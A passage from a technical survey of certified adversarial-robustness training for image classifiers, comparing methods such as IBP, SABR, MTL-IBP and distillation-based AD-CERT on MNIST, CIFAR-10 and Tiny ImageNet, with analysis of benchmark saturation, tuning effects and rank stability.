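Fast, incomplete verifiers do not always rank models in the same order as complete ones, though. Kaulen and colleagues compared how the two ranked the selected models, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the correlation was between 0.84 and 1 for every method. At 2/255, it was 0.74 for IBP but only 0.33 for MTL-IBP, based on ten models. Someone with only an incomplete verifier would probably choose a different MTL-IBP model from someone with a complete one. The published fronts for comparing the methods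 use complete verification, so they do not show which method is best when only incomplete verification is available.

### Shorter time limits

Kaulen and colleagues also tested whether the customary limit of 1,000 seconds per image is necessary. On CIFAR-10, lowering it to 100 seconds left the Pareto fronts largely unchanged. At 2/255, the lower limit cut the total time for verifying the selected MTL-IBP models from 1,311 to 208 hours, and for SABR from 1,585 to 227 hours. The paper describes this as a more than tenfold reduction, but these figures give factors of 6.3 and 7.0.

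Tiny ImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds, and the time savings were smaller. Verification time fell from 208 to 119 hours for MTL-IBP and from 888 to 445 hours for SABR. Longer limits still raised certified accuracy on both datasets, usually without changing which models were on the front. Kaulen and colleagues therefore recommend short limits for finding good models and long ones for the final results reported in a paper.

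They also urge researchers to develop verification methods that need less computation, rather than certify a few more images with ever longer time limits. One reason is that only groups with large computing clusters can run the current procedure. Their time-limit study only partly supports this. A limit of 100 seconds still leaves time for branch-and-bound, and 208 hours for ten CNN7 models is about 21 hours each on an H100, a data-centre GPU. On a network where branch-and-bound makes little progress in 100 seconds, certified accuracy would be close to what the incomplete bounds give, and those bounds ranked the six CTBench networks in nearly the reverse order.

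## How much room is left on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Complete verification is slow on networks much larger than CNN7, so researchers still compare most new training methods on CNN7 with MNIST and CIFAR-10. These comparisons are useful only if a better method gets a clearly better score. That can fail because scores are already close to the highest possible value, or because they have stopped rising far below it, which points to an unsolved problem.

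### Distance from the ceiling

Nobody knows the highest certified accuracy that CNN7 could reach. Its standard accuracy after ordinary training is too high an estimate, because training for robustness usually lowers standard accuracy. The adversarial accuracy of a CNN7 trained only against attacks is a closer estimate, though stronger attacks could lower it and better training could raise it.

The table compares both figures with certified accuracies from 2018 and from recent papers, all in percent. The 2018 accuracies are converted from the verified errors of Gowal and colleagues. The recent ones come from AD-CERT, except for the 94.00% on MNIST, which Kaulen and colleagues reached with IBP. The last two columns come from CTBench, which tested two kinds of adversarial training. The table uses the better one in each setting.

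| Setting | Certified, 2018 | Certified, recent | Adversarial, after adversarial training | Standard, after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.77 | 98.53 | 98.97 | 99.50 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.95 | 94.00 | 95.02 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 50.02 | 65.08 | 72.42 | 91.27 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 32.04 | 35.84 | 42.48 | 91.27 |

On MNIST, the recent scores are 0.4 and 1.0 points below the adversarial accuracy, or 44 and 102 of the 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-10, the gap is about 7 points at both radii.

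Progress has been uneven. The 2018 paper raised the best certified accuracy of a single network from 80.68% to 91.95% on MNIST at 0.3, and from 21.78% to 32.04% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In the eight years since, later work has added about 2 points on MNIST and 4 on CIFAR-10 at those settings. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where IBP was slightly behind the method of Wong and colleagues in 2018, certified accuracy has since risen by 15 points.

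### A test for saturation

Training starts from random weights and uses the images in a random order, so two runs with the same settings but different random seeds produce networks with slightly different scores. A benchmark is saturated when the differences between methods are no larger than this variation.

A standard statistical test, the analysis of variance, makes this comparison precise. Suppose that researchers train each method n times. Even if all methods were equally good, their average scores would differ a little, with a variance of about 1/n of the variance between single runs. The test uses the ratio

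F = n × (variance of the methods' averages) / (average variance between runs of one method).

If the methods are equally good, F is usually around 1. With six methods and three runs each, it exceeds 3.1 by chance only one time in 20.

Few papers before CTBench allowed such a test. Mao and colleagues write that researchers usually copied the scores of rival methods from earlier papers, which had used different verifiers, time limits and training schedules. The published scores were also the best of three runs, which raises a score by about 0.85 standard deviations on average. Two papers can therefore report different scores just because they handle repeated runs differently.

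For CTBench, Mao and colleagues put six certified training methods into one codebase. Every method trains CNN7 from the same kind of initial weights, and the same verifier checks the results with the same time limit. They tuned each method separately, adjusting its own parameters (such as λ in SABR and α in MTL-IBP), the balance between the ordinary and robust losses, and the weight of an L1 penalty, which reduces overfitting by discouraging large weights.

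CTBench also corrected how earlier code handled batch normalisation. In some implementations, the means and variances used for normalisation changed between calculating the ordinary loss and calculating the robust loss, so one training step combined losses from what were in effect two different networks. CTBench sets these values once per batch.

The main CTBench results use one fixed random seed. A supplementary set gives averages and standard deviations over three seeds, which is enough for the test. The next table shows the certified accuracies (%) and the F calculated from them.

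| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.25 ± 0.03 | 93.82 ± 0.10 | 55.32 ± 0.68 | 34.99 ± 0.28 |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.17 ± 0.05 | 93.84 ± 0.12 | 56.69 ± 0.58 | 32.49 ± 0.18 |
| SABR | 98.42 ± 0.03 | 93.64 ± 0.06 | 63.62 ± 0.22 | 34.97 ± 0.62 |
| TAPS | 98.50 ± 0.04 | 93.90 ± 0.11 | 61.37 ± 0.09 | 34.89 ± 0.40 |
| STAPS | 98.38 ± 0.10 | 93.60 ± 0.05 | 63.96 ± 0.27 | 35.32 ± 0.25 |
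| MTL-IBP | 98.31 ± 0.06 | 93.82 ± 0.21 | 64.00 ± 0.37 | 35.23 ± 0.18 |
| F, all six | 13 | 3.0 | 255 | 27 |
| F, without CROWN-IBP | | | | 0.7 |

**MNIST at 0.3** is only just saturated by this test. In the main results, the six methods score between 93.64% and 93.95%, a range of 31 images. The averages of TAPS and STAPS differ by 0.30 points, which would look convincing if only those two methods were compared. But six methods form 15 pairs, and chance produces a gap this wide between the best and worst of six somewhat more than one time in 20.

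Results on MNIST at 0.1 are closer to their ceiling. Repeated runs agree within a few images, and the full range across methods is only 33 images, so the differences between methods are probably real but too small to matter much.

**CIFAR-10 at 8/255** is saturated for every method except CROWN-IBP, though scores are far from any plausible ceiling. The other five methods score between 35.11% and 35.41% in the main results, but repeated runs of a single method vary by up to 0.62 points, so their order is close to arbitrary. STAPS, for example, is fifth of the six in the main results and first in the averages. CROWN-IBP's low score may come from loss fusion, because it reached 34.41% on CIFAR-10 when Kaulen and colleagues ran it without loss fusion.

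**CIFAR-10 at 2/255** is the only one of the four settings with large differences between methods. MTL-IBP scores nearly 9 points higher than IBP, but the top three methods, SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP, are within 0.4 points of each other. For these three alone, F is 1.5, below the 5.1 needed for significance at the 5% level. The setting can separate strong methods from weak ones, but three runs are too few to rank the strongest.

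Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the variation, and all the runs use the same test images. If a network certifies 94% of one set of 10,000 images, its score on another set of the same size would typically differ from its long-run rate by about 0.24 points. For a network that certifies 35%, the typical difference is about 0.48 points. These differences partly cancel when researchers compare methods on the same images, but they matter for claims about progress on MNIST or CIFAR-10 in general.

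### Settings and code can matter more than the method

On MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3, IBP's published certified accuracy was 93.10%. The CTBench code reached 93.18% with the same settings and 93.80% after further tuning. That tuning gain of 0.62 points is twice the range across all six methods. The best newer method led IBP by 0.52 points in the literature but by only 0.15 in CTBench.

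The choice of L1 penalty has a similar effect on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Adding the smallest penalty that Mao and colleagues tried lowered IBP's certified accuracy from 35.28% to 34.36%. This drop of 0.92 points is three times the range across the five tied methods.

The choice of code and settings can affect scores even more. On the smaller CNN5, IBP certified 92.88% of the MNIST images with the code and settings of CTBench, but only 81.81% with those of De Palma and colleagues. For SABR and MTL-IBP, the differences were 1.8 and 1.0 points. Comparing IBP's score from one codebase with MTL-IBP's from the other could therefore make MTL-IBP look far better or slightly worse, depending on which codebase was used for which method.

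### What 300 trials per method found

Kaulen and colleagues tuned the methods more thoroughly, optimising both standard and certified accuracy. They used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to predict both accuracies from a method's hyperparameters. It then tries the hyperparameters expected to improve the Pareto front most, updates the model with the result, and repeats. For each method and benchmark setting, they ran three searches of 100 trials from different random seeds and merged the resulting fronts.

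The program could also change settings that earlier papers had fixed, such as the warm-up length and the training radius. One of these settings was the gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the verified loss, which Gowal and colleagues used in 2018 and later papers dropped. Restoring this shift was among the most important changes for IBP and CROWN-IBP.

On MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3, a tuned IBP network reached 94.00% certified accuracy, more than any method in CTBench, even though the verifier had 300 seconds per image instead of 1,000. The listed models for MTL-IBP and SABR reached 93.73% and 93.55%. Kaulen and colleagues suspect that IBP-based training has reached a limit there and advise readers to treat small reported gains with caution. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, which introduced AD-CERT in 2026, also calls performance on MNIST saturated.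 AD-CERT reached 93.98%, which is two fewer certified images than the tuned IBP network.

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, all four methods in the study contributed models to the combined Pareto front. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. IBP's results at this radius support that conclusion, as its certified accuracy rose from 32.04% in 2018 to 34.97% in the work of Shi and colleagues in 2021, 35.28% in CTBench and 35.35% after the 300 trials. Most of the improvement since 2018 therefore came from better normalisation, initial weights and tuning, and newer losses added little.

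AD-CERT's 35.84% is 0.49 points above the tuned IBP network. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.5 points as insignificant, because that was the largest standard deviation they saw when they retrained their models with three seeds. The AD-CERT paper also lists 35.60% for the method in a second comparison with the same settings.

Certified accuracy alone doesn't reflect some of the progress at this radius. In CTBench, MTL-IBP, the newer method, had a standard accuracy 5.8 points higher than IBP's at nearly the same certified accuracy. Tuning reduced that advantage to 1.6 points. The tuned IBP model has 52.59% standard and 35.09% certified accuracy, and the MTL-IBP model has 54.18% and 35.27%.

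Tuning changed the comparison more at 2/255. CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy rose from 57.11% in CTBench to 60.94%, which cut its gap to MTL-IBP from 7.3 points to 3.6. Its standard accuracy rose from 67.60% to 76.33%. The best listed SABR and MTL-IBP models had certified accuracies of 64.44% and 64.54%, a difference of ten images. IBP stayed at 55.99%, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the large gap between IBP and the newest methods at this radius.

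### Choosing settings on the test images

Researchers in this field usually pick the settings that score best on the test images and then report that same score. The network never trains on these images, but some settings score well on them partly by luck, and picking the highest score favours those settings.

If 100 equally good models had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best score would on average be about 0.75 points above the mean. That is more than twice the range of the five tied methods at 8/255, but it is only an illustration, because real trials are not equally good.

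Kaulen and colleagues followed the custom of tuning on the test set in their main study so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones, and then tested the effect of doing so. They set aside a random 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images, repeated the search using those images to guide it, and scored the chosen models on the test set. Every resulting front at 2/255, and almost every one at 8/255, was worse than its counterpart tuned on the test set.

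They conclude that published scores are substantially inflated. The direction of the effect is clear, but it may have more than one cause. Holding out 20% of the images leaves 40,000 for training instead of 50,000. If the final models also trained on the smaller set, having less data explains part of the drop in scores.

Luck also affected which settings were selected. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the selected settings with three seeds, the average scores no longer formed a Pareto front, because some settings now beat others on both accuracies. A search that trains each setting only once favors settings whose single run happened to go well.

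All methods benefit from inflated scores, so the inflation does not necessarily favour any one of them. But a method with more adjustable parameters, or one whose developers ran more trials, has more chances to score well by luck. That matters little for the 9-point gap at 2/255, but it matters a lot for gaps of a few tenths of a point.

### Images that every method fails on

For each test image, Mao and colleagues counted how many of the six networks a verifier could certify. They compared the counts with those expected if each network failed on a random set of images, independently of the others. The expected counts are in brackets.

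| Setting | Certified on none of the six | On one to five | On all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 93 (0) | 164 | 9,743 (9,062) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 452 (0) | 368 | 9,180 (6,816) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2,350 (35) | 3,339 | 4,311 (507) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5,206 (766) | 2,526 | 2,268 (18) |

On MNIST at perturbation radius 0.3, each of the six networks fails on 605 to 636 images, and all six fail on the same 452. Mao and colleagues see this as a sign that each image has an intrinsic difficulty, and suggest training on easier images first. However, some overlap was certain because a badly written digit is harder for any classifier, so it is easy to reject the hypothesis that the networks fail independently.

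The middle column is more useful for judging the benchmark. At 0.3, the six methods differ on only 368 MNIST images and have the same result on the other 9,632. The best network fails on 153 images that the verifier certified for at least one of the others. A new method could therefore gain up to 1.5 points over the best network, about five times the range between the six methods, without certifying any of the 452 images on which all six fail.

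By contrast, the methods have nearly equal scores on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but certify different images. The images certified for at least one of the six networks make up 47.9% of the test set, although no network reaches 36% alone. A user could not simply combine the certificates, since two networks may be certified for different classes on the same image. Some of the disagreement may also come from random seeds rather than the methods. Still, the total makes it hard to argue that about 65% of these images are impossible to certify at this radius.

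Most MNIST failures persist when the network size changes. With IBP at 0.3, the verifier failed on 771 images for CNN5 and 620 for CNN7, and 526 of these were the same. About 85% of the failures for the larger network, CNN7, were therefore also failures for CNN5, and the shares for SABR and MTL-IBP are almost identical. CNN7 removes about a third of CNN5's failures but adds 94 new ones.

### Data, network or method

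For the CTBench networks, adversarial accuracy exceeds certified accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.8 points on MNIST at 0.3 and by 0.2 to 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Even a perfect verifier could not raise certified accuracy by more than this gap, so the verifier is not the main reason progress has stalled.

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 can exceed 36%. SortNet, a network built to be 1-Lipschitz, reaches 40.39%, according to the comparison in the AD-CERT paper. Its standard accuracy of 54.84% is also higher than that of the CNN7 networks in CTBench. SortNet does worse in the other settings, with a certified accuracy of 93.40% on MNIST at 0.3, slightly below the CNN7 methods, and 56.94% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, about 8 points below AD-CERT. The stall at 8/255 is therefore specific to IBP-based training of ReLU networks, while on MNIST two very different approaches reach almost the same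 score.

A shortage of training images could still limit the scores. The usual sign would be overfitting, where a network does much better on its training images than on new ones. Mao and colleagues often saw this with settings from earlier papers and used the L1 penalty to counter it. At 8/255, however, the best penalty was zero for all six certified methods, which suggests that overfitting was a minor problem there. A more direct test is to add images from a generative model, such as a diffusion model, while keeping the network and method the same. If certified accuracy rises, a lack of data was part of the cause.

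CNN7 can be more robust than certified training makes it. Adversarial training at 8/255 gives it 78.95% standard accuracy and 42.48% adversarial accuracy, both well above what any certified method achieves on the same network, but its certified accuracy is about zero. A different network might be easier to certify, although doubling CNN7's width gained less than a point at this radius.

The tuned settings in CTBench suggest that the training method limits the scores at the larger radius. At 2/255, the best SABR network propagates a box with 10% of the training radius, and the best MTL-IBP network gives the IBP loss a weight of 0.01. At 8/255, these values rise to 70% and 0.5, and STAPS uses a box with 90% of the radius. The newer methods improve on IBP by relaxing its constraints, but at 8/255 they need most of those constraints to keep the network certifiable. Tuning therefore moves them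 back towards IBP, and their scores are close to IBP's.

Measurements of the trained networks agree with this. At small radii on both datasets, networks with looser IBP bounds always had higher certified accuracy. At large radii, there was no clear relation. Mao and colleagues also counted the neurons that an unperturbed image activates. On MNIST, TAPS and MTL-IBP kept more neurons active when the radius rose to 0.3, but IBP did not. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adversarial training kept more neurons active, but none of the certified methods did.

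## Results on Tiny ImageNet and 64×64 ImageNet, and whether rankings carry over

The best certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet has risen by about 15 points since 2020, whereas a new training method on MNIST now certifies at most a few more images out of 10,000. Papers evaluate methods on Tiny ImageNet at only one radius, 1/255, which is half the smaller radius used on CIFAR-10.

### Tiny ImageNet since 2020

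The table lists the main steps up to 2025, with accuracies in percent.

| Year | Method | Source | Network | Standard | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP | Xu and colleagues | WideResNet | 27.82 | 15.86 |
| 2021 | IBP | Shi and colleagues | CNN7 | 25.92 | 17.87 |
| 2022 | SABR | Müller and colleagues | CNN7 | 28.85 | 20.46 |
| 2023 | STAPS | Mao and colleagues (TAPS paper) | CNN7 | 28.98 | 22.16 |
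| 2023 | MTL-IBP | De Palma and colleagues | CNN7 | 37.56 | 26.09 |
| 2023 | CC-IBP | De Palma and colleagues | CNN7 | 38.61 | 26.39 |
| 2025 | MTL-IBP | Mao and colleagues (CTBench) | CNN7 | 35.97 | 27.73 |

Later papers quote 17.87% for Shi and colleagues, whose own comparison of networks gave 17.64%. CC-IBP is closely related to MTL-IBP, but it averages the score margins under attack with the IBP bounds on those margins and computes a single loss from the result, whereas MTL-IBP averages two losses.

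In 2026 Kaulen and colleagues reached 30.67% by tuning existing methods with 300 trials each. They chose the settings on the same images that produced the score, so luck probably explains some of their 2.9-point lead over CTBench, but probably not all of it. Repeated runs in CTBench had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4 points on this dataset, so the best of 300 runs that differed only by chance would beat the average by only about 0.6 to 1.2 points.

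The largest jump in the table came in 2023 with MTL-IBP and CC-IBP, but their new losses probably account for little of it. When De Palma and colleagues tuned SABR themselves on Tiny ImageNet, it performed about as well as their own methods. In later runs from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), average certified accuracy was 26.46% for SABR, 26.45% for CC-IBP and 26.37% for MTL-IBP. SABR had scored 20.46% in 2022, so better settings added about six points.

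CTBench did not find those settings, and its SABR network certified only 20.96% of the images. The network's adversarial accuracy was 21.16%, 0.2 points higher, which suggests that training had constrained it more than the verifier required. In De Palma's runs, SABR's adversarial accuracy was 29.77%, more than three points above its certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues mostly kept the published value of λ, the relative size of SABR's small box. They raised it when the verifier left many images undecided, but had no matching rule for lowering it.

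Their search for MTL-IBP settings may also have missed better ones, because the best IBP weight for Tiny ImageNet (0.05) and the best L1 penalty (5 × 10⁻⁵) were the largest values they tried. That would fit the higher score that Kaulen and colleagues found.

### How far the network limits the score

With ordinary training, CNN7 classifies only 47.96% of the Tiny ImageNet validation images correctly, so it gets more than half of them wrong even without adversarial perturbations. The next table uses CTBench scores to split the gap between 100% and MTL-IBP's certified accuracy into three steps, in percentage points. The first step goes from 100% down to the accuracy with ordinary training, the second to the best adversarial accuracy of an adversarially trained CNN7, and the third to MTL-IBP's certified accuracy.

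| Setting | Errors after ordinary training | Further loss under attack, after adversarial training | Further loss to certified accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 8.7 | 18.9 | 8.0 | 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 8.7 | 48.8 | 7.1 | 35.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 52.0 | 14.8 | 5.4 | 27.7 |

On Tiny ImageNet, certified accuracy falls 72 points short of 100%, and errors on unperturbed images account for 52 of those points. A certified network that matched the adversarial accuracy of adversarial training would gain only 5.4 points, and the 30.67% reported by Kaulen and colleagues already achieves more than half of that gain. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, most of the loss instead comes from a lack of robustness.

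The same network might exceed 47.96% with a stronger training recipe, since Mao and colleagues augmented the training images only with horizontal flips and small shifts. But as long as CNN7 misclassifies about half of the images, a Tiny ImageNet score measures both ordinary image recognition and certified training. A method can raise certified accuracy just by preserving more of the network's standard accuracy.

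### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two papers from 2026 try to do this with knowledge distillation, in which one network, the student, is trained to imitate another, the teacher. In both papers, the teacher is a CNN7 trained adversarially, so it is accurate and hard to attack but hard to verify. The student is also a CNN7.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss for differences between the features of the two networks. The features are the 512 values that enter the last layer. For one feature, let t be the teacher's value on the unperturbed image, h the student's value on the attacked image, and [l, u] the student's IBP bounds. CC-Dist computes

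l′ = (1 − α)h + αl and u′ = (1 − α)h + αu,

and the penalty for the feature is the larger of (l′ − t)² and (u′ − t)².

Suppose t = 2, h = 3, the bounds are [1, 7] and α = 0.1. Then l′ = 2.8 and u′ = 3.4, and the penalty is (3.4 − 2)² = 1.96. At α = 0 the penalty would be 1, because only the attacked image would count. At α = 1 it would be 25, from the upper IBP bound. As α grows, the penalty depends less on the attack and more on the bounds, as does the CC-IBP loss, which uses the same α. The total loss includes five times the penalty's average over all features.

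De Palma trained CC-IBP and CC-Dist six times in each setting. The table gives the average accuracies (%) without and with distillation.

| Setting | Standard | Adversarial | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83 → 81.59 | 69.03 → 70.62 | 63.51 → 64.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13 → 55.18 | 36.06 → 36.40 | 34.89 → 35.05 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31 → 43.86 | 30.00 → 32.30 | 26.45 → 27.61 |
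| 64×64 ImageNet, 1/255 | 26.41 → 28.62 | 16.75 → 18.35 | 13.56 → 14.12 |

Certified accuracy rose by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 1.2 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.6 on 64×64 ImageNet. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap in any of these settings. Relative to the starting score, the gain was about 1.4% on CIFAR-10 and just over 4% on the two harder datasets. At 8/255, only the gain in standard accuracy was clear.

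Distillation had much the same effect on other training methods. It raised the certified accuracy of SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R by 0.8 to 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and by 0.9 to 1.1 points on Tiny ImageNet. With four runs each, only the gains for MTL-IBP were statistically clear. At 8/255, SABR and MTL-IBP lost about 0.1 points, well within the variation between runs.

The teachers could sometimes be certified. De Palma's verifier certified the teacher on 17.4% of the first 500 Tiny ImageNet validation images and the student on 32.6%. CTBench's figure of about zero for networks like the teacher is based on only ten images. A network with a true rate of 17.4% would fail on all ten randomly chosen images about 15% of the time.

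The other method, AD-CERT, comes from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. It compares the class probabilities of the two networks instead of their features. Its loss is

L = (1 − α) · KL(teacher on the original image, student on the attacked image) + α · L_IBP,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. AD-CERT is MTL-IBP with the true label in the adversarial part replaced by the teacher's probabilities.

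This replacement gives the student a finite target. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 70% and "dog" 20%, the distillation term is lowest when the student's score for "cat" exceeds its score for "dog" by log(0.7/0.2), or about 1.25. With a true label, a wider margin always lowers the loss, so no finite margin minimizes it. The AD-CERT paper suggests that the finite target makes the training problem smoother.

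The student also has to be trained on attacked images. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 without an IBP term, a student trained to match its teacher only on unperturbed images had an adversarial accuracy of 30.72%, compared with 72.41% for the teacher. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities under attack reached 73.62%.

The next table compares certified accuracies (%) as the AD-CERT paper lists them. The first column of scores is for the best CTBench network without distillation.

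| Setting | Best in CTBench | CC-Dist | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.52 | not listed | 98.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.95 | not listed | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.41 | 64.60 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.41 | 35.52 | 35.84 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 27.73 | 27.88 | 28.19 |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in every setting, but it leads CC-Dist by no more than half a point. CC-Dist has higher standard accuracy in all three settings where both have results. On Tiny ImageNet, the difference is 3.7 points (43.78% against 40.06%).

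The AD-CERT paper's second comparison used the same code, teacher and verifier for both methods. AD-CERT's lead grew to 5.4 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 4.1 on Tiny ImageNet, mostly because CC-Dist fell to 59.80% and 23.57%, about four to five points below De Palma's own averages. Both methods used AD-CERT's settings. The paper notes that the most important shared settings match De Palma's, and names the teacher as the main remaining difference. CC-Dist's Tiny ImageNet score differs by 4.0 points between the two codebases, while the two methods differ by 0.3 points when each runs in its developer's code.

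### 64×64 ImageNet

Few groups go beyond Tiny ImageNet. The table gives results on downscaled ImageNet, all at a radius of 1/255 and in percent.

| Year | Method | Source | Network | Standard | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | IBP | Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-10-10 | 15.96 | 6.13 |
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | Xu and colleagues | WideResNet | 16.23 | 8.73 |
| 2022 | SortNet | SortNet's developers | SortNet | 14.79 | 9.54 |
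| 2023 | CC-IBP | De Palma and colleagues | CNN7 | 19.62 | 11.87 |
| 2023 | MTL-IBP | De Palma and colleagues | CNN7 | 20.15 | 12.13 |
| 2023 | Exp-IBP | De Palma and colleagues | CNN7 | 22.73 | 13.30 |
| 2026 | CC-IBP | De Palma | CNN7 | 26.41 | 13.56 |
| 2026 | CC-Dist | De Palma | CNN7 | 28.62 | 14.12 |

Even the weakest of the three 2023 networks beat the best earlier results by 3.39 points in standard accuracy and 2.33 in certified accuracy. De Palma and colleagues report that all three methods also beat the earlier certified accuracies when complete verification is replaced with incomplete verifiers, which need less computation.

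CNN7 now leads on a dataset where the early results came from WideResNets, but this is weak evidence that CNN7 is the better network, because the loss and the training recipe changed too. A WideResNet trained with MTL-IBP or CC-IBP might do better still, especially since the WideResNet was the best of the four networks that Xu and colleagues compared on Tiny ImageNet.

Exp-IBP's lead over its two relatives is also doubtful, because De Palma and colleagues ran complete verification only on networks trained with α of at least 0.05. Exp-IBP multiplies powers of the two losses instead of averaging them:

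L = L_adv^(1 − α) · L_ver^α

For the same α, the Exp-IBP loss never exceeds the MTL-IBP loss. If the adversarial loss is 2 and the IBP loss is 50, α = 0.05 gives 4.4 for MTL-IBP but only about 2.3 for Exp-IBP. The cutoff therefore forced MTL-IBP and CC-IBP to put more weight on the IBP bounds than may have been ideal, and De Palma and colleagues expected smaller values of α to work better. On Tiny ImageNet, the three methods were within 0.3 points of each other. By 2026, CC-IBP had gained 1.7 points of certified accuracy and 6.8 points of standard accuracy on 64×64 ImageNet. Distillation then added a third as much certified accuracy.

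The list is short mainly because training takes so much compute. Training all six CTBench methods once on Tiny ImageNet took about 316 hours in total on a single GPU. At the same speed and number of epochs, doing this on 64×64 ImageNet, which has about 13 times as many images, would take about 170 days, not counting tuning, repeated runs or verification. TAPS and STAPS would take even longer than this estimate assumes, because their attacks run once per class and 64×64 ImageNet has more classes. CTBench and the AD-CERT paper leave the dataset out, and De Palma tested only CC-Dist on it, skipping distillation for SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R because of the compute required.

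Verifying only part of the validation set saves time but can mislead. On the first 500 images of 64×64 ImageNet, one of De Palma's CC-Dist networks had a certified accuracy of 5.6%, compared with an average of 14.12% in the main results. A random sample of 500 images would rarely be off by more than about three points. The gap may be due to the images being sorted by class. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the first 500 would then cover only ten of the 1,000 classes.

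De Palma's runs also allow a comparison between Tiny ImageNet and 64×64 ImageNet, which have the same resolution and were both tested with CNN7 at radius 1/255. On Tiny ImageNet, the student's average certified accuracy was 81% of its teacher's adversarial accuracy (27.61% against 34.17%). On 64×64 ImageNet it was 56% (14.12% against 25.34%). The corresponding ratios in the two CIFAR-10 settings were 88% and 84%. The network could evidently learn to resist attacks on many more ImageNet images than certified training secured. More classes and more varied images may make certified training harder, but the amount of compute needed for tuning on ImageNet could also have kept the score down.

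None of these comparisons includes full-resolution ImageNet. To show how far certified accuracy lags behind accuracy under attack, De Palma and colleagues contrast two published results. An adversarially trained network withstood attacks of radius 4/255 on 57.70% of ImageNet images, while the best certified accuracy at the time was SortNet's 9.54%, at radius 1/255 on images downscaled to 64×64.

At the usual ImageNet resolution of 224×224, CNN7 with its Tiny ImageNet strides would have about 10 million ReLU units instead of 820,000, and its wide linear layer would need 206 million weights instead of 17 million. A larger stride or a pooling layer would reduce both numbers, but the network would no longer be the standard CNN7.

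### Ranking the six methods

Few methods have results on 64×64 ImageNet, so Tiny ImageNet is the hardest dataset on which several methods can be ranked. If the rankings from MNIST and CIFAR-10 hold there, researchers can develop methods on small images and expect the best ones to stay ahead.

The table ranks the six certified methods in CTBench by certified accuracy, from 1 (best) to 6 (worst). Tied methods each get the average of their ranks.

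| Method | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| CROWN-IBP | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 2.5 |
| SABR | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| TAPS | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| STAPS | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| MTL-IBP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Correlation with Tiny ImageNet | | 0.77 | −0.03 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Correlation using three-run averages | | 0.77 | 0.37 | −0.09 | −0.12 |

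These are Spearman's rank correlations, which can be as low as −1 when two orders are opposite. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. For Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10 at 2/255, four of the six methods have the same rank in both settings. CROWN-IBP and SABR each differ by two places, so Σd² = 4 + 4 = 8 and ρ = 1 − 48/210 = 0.77.

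CIFAR-10 at 2/255 seems to predict the Tiny ImageNet ranking fairly well, and the other settings do not seem to predict it at all, but the comparison covers only six methods. Of the 720 possible orders, 37 have a correlation of at least 0.77 with any given order, so chance alone would produce a correlation as high as the one for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 about 5% of the time.

Rankings are noisier in some settings than in others. Five of the six methods are statistically tied on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and both MNIST settings are close to saturation. Averaging three runs instead of using one changes the correlation for 8/255 from −0.03 to 0.37. Rankings this unstable cannot predict rankings on other datasets, even if the underlying quality of the methods carries over perfectly.

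Tiny ImageNet is not saturated. The F test that revealed the ties on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 gives about 310 on Tiny ImageNet's three-run averages, even higher than for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The value is high mostly because MTL-IBP leads by more than 5 points. IBP is more than a point behind the rest. The four methods in between are within 0.9 points of each other, and their order is only slightly more reliable than chance.

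Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. MTL-IBP and STAPS are practically tied on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. They are still first and second on Tiny ImageNet, but 5.5 points apart. The CIFAR-10 result alone gives no reason to prefer MTL-IBP.

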